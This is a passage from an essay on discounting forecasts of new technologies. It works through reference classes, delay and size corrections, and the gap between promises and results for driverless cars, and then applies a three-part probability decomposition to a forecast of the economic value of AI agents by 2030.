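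| Reference class | Start | After promoters' confidence | After one strong piece of evidence | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies like NFTs | 5% | 6% | 21% | 57% |
| Technologies like driverless cars | 20% | 22% | 56% | 86% |
| Technologies like smartphones | 80% | 82% | 95% | 99% |

Two people who start out giving a technology a 5% and an 80% chance of success still disagree after hearing a promoter, but after two strong pieces of evidence both think success is more likely than not. Arguing about the right reference class is therefore most useful when a technology is new and there is little other evidence. There is now plenty of evidence about the use and revenue of coding agents, but much less for agents that book travel, so the class still matters a great deal for them.

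The last column assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent. Agents' rising test scores and Anthropic's rising revenue are not independent, because better models contributed to both. Counting them as two full pieces of evidence would make a listener overconfident.

### Discounts on probability, date and size

Kahneman's team needed to correct its forecast in three ways. It should have lowered the probability of finishing to about 60%, based on the record of earlier teams. It expected to take 18 to 30 months and took 96, so its estimate was too low by a factor of 3 to 5. Hardly anyone used the curriculum, so its effect was also smaller than the team had expected. A team that corrected only the date would have planned for eight years of work without considering whether the project was worth doing.

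The first two corrections combine as follows:

P(by the promised date) = P(it ever happens) × P(it is on time, given that it happens)

Suppose a promised product has a 70% chance of ever arriving. If it does arrive, it has a 20% chance of being on time and a 50% chance of taking no more than twice as long as promised. The chance that it arrives is therefore 14% by the promised date and 35% within twice the promised time. Allowing more time does not change the 30% chance that it never arrives.

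Sellers have reasons to promise early dates. Understanding AI reports that Andrej Karpathy, though optimistic about the technology, believes the need to raise money has pushed AI leaders towards unrealistic dates. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* describes computer-game companies that repeatedly announce release dates they don't keep, to discourage customers from buying a rival's game. Todd found that what AI leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months, which suggests doubling their short-range timelines as a rough rule. Doubling everyone's timelines would be a mistake, because AI researchers, most of whom had less to sell, expected famous mathematics problems to take decades longer than they did.

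For size, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* gives a formula that moves a forecast towards the average of its class:

corrected forecast = class average + *r* × (forecast − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the forecaster's past predictions and the actual results, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. If a planner expects a railway to cost $4 billion, similar railways cost $7 billion on average, and *r* is 0.6, the corrected forecast is $5.2 billion. The formula also applies to promised benefits. If a supplier promises that an agent will cut a department's costs by 50%, similar software has cut them by 10%, and *r* is 0.3, the corrected forecast is a saving of 22%. A supplier with no record of accurate predictions would have an *r* close to zero, so the buyer should expect a saving of about 10%.

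A reader can also discount the same error twice. If a base rate counts only claims that came true on time and in full, it already allows for delays and disappointing results, so pushing back the predicted date as well would be too harsh. Most hit rates for older forecasts count late successes as misses, but a reader should check this before using one.

### Driverless cars as the late but real case

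Driverless cars show how differently the three discounts can apply to one technology. Executives made many dated promises about them between 2012 and 2019:

| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google: ordinary people can experience a self-driving car within five years | September 2017 | Test passengers in April 2017, with staff at the wheel; driverless rides for the public in October 2020 |
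| Ford: mass production of fully autonomous cars for ride-hailing | 2021 | Missed; Argo AI, which Ford funded to develop the technology, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft: autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides | September 2021 | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla: more than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Missed |

Brin made a capability claim in September 2012. Driverless public rides began about eight years later, a delay factor of 1.6. A lenient grader could say he was on time, since members of the public were already riding in the cars in 2017. Zimmer made an adoption claim in 2016 that has not come true more than ten years later, so its delay factor is at least 2 and rising.

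Economic claims did even worse. Brooks (2022), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, recalls that in 2018 the press and public thought truck-driving jobs were about to disappear. But the United States had more heavy-truck drivers in 2023 than in 2018.

AI boomed after the start of 2024, and Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, kept expanding, although driverless cars could easily have looked like a failure at the time. California had suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The Los Angeles Times article *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) described sceptics as vindicated after "relentless promises" from promoters. It quoted Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has graded his own dated predictions every year since 2018, warning that another "AI winter"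 might be just around the corner.

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). In May 2024 it was giving about 50,000 a week nationwide. People who took the unmet promises of the 2010s as proof that driverless cars would never work were wrong.

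The service is still much smaller than promised. At September's rate, Waymo provides one ride per Californian every two years. Hubbard adds that its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which makes each passenger mile cost almost twice as much as each mile driven. Human-driven taxis have the same problem, but the promised savings depended on driverless cars being much cheaper.

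Waymo's cars also can't go everywhere. On 11 November 2026, more than nine years past Brin's deadline, California barred them from freeways after several drove into construction zones. The state's regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

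Agents should spread faster than driverless cars in some ways, because a company can start using one without a permit for each city and can have its staff check the output. But an agent trusted to act alone will encounter unusual cases, such as an invoice in an unfamiliar format, just as driverless cars encounter construction zones. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, Brooks (2026) considers the rate of human intervention the key measure for driverless cars. It would be a good measure for agents too, since a company saves little by replacing a worker with an agent that needs someone watching it.

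### An agent forecast in three parts

McKinsey's $2.9 trillion figure needs more precise wording before anyone can judge whether it was right. One version is that in 2030 agents will do $2.9 trillion worth of work in the United States, nearly a tenth of US output, after subtracting the cost of checking and correcting that work.

The evidence for capability is fairly strong. The best agents already complete about 41% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, and they have four more years to improve. They do much worse on ordinary company work, so 85% seems reasonable.

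Adoption is the weakest part of the claim. Generative AI might have saved about 1.4% of all American working hours in August 2025. For the claim to come true, employers would have to increase that saving more than sixfold and trust agents with much of the work. Even if agents are good enough, a 25% chance of that happening by 2030 is fairly generous.

The economic part asks whether all that work will really be worth $2.9 trillion. Checking may absorb some of the gain, and companies may use cheap agents for reports that nobody needed. Call it 50%. These are rough judgements, not measurements, but multiplying them shows which discount matters most:

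| Claim | Capability | Adoption, given capability | Economic value, given both | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.9 trillion a year by 2030 | 85% | 25% | 50% | 11% |
| $2.9 trillion a year by 2035 | 95% | 60% | 60% | 34% |
| $1 trillion a year by 2030 | 95% | 55% | 60% | 31% |

Allowing five more years or cutting the predicted size by about two-thirds roughly triples the probability. The 11% figure reflects doubt about the date and size, and doesn't imply that agents will come to nothing.

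In the first row, a promoter might choose 95%, 65% and 80%, for a result of 49%, while a sceptic might choose 60%, 10% and 40%, for a result of about 2%. Their capability estimates differ by a factor of 1.6 and their adoption estimates by a factor of 6.5, so a careful count of the work companies hand over to agents would do more to settle their disagreement than another test of what agents can do.

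This method can make any claim look unlikely if the claim is divided into enough steps. Multiplying ten steps with an 80% chance each gives 11%, which is too low if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Each estimate should therefore assume that the earlier steps have already happened. A sceptic who gives adoption a 10% chance should picture a United States in which agents can already do trillions of dollars' worth of work, and explain why companies would leave most of it to people when their competitors could give it to agents.
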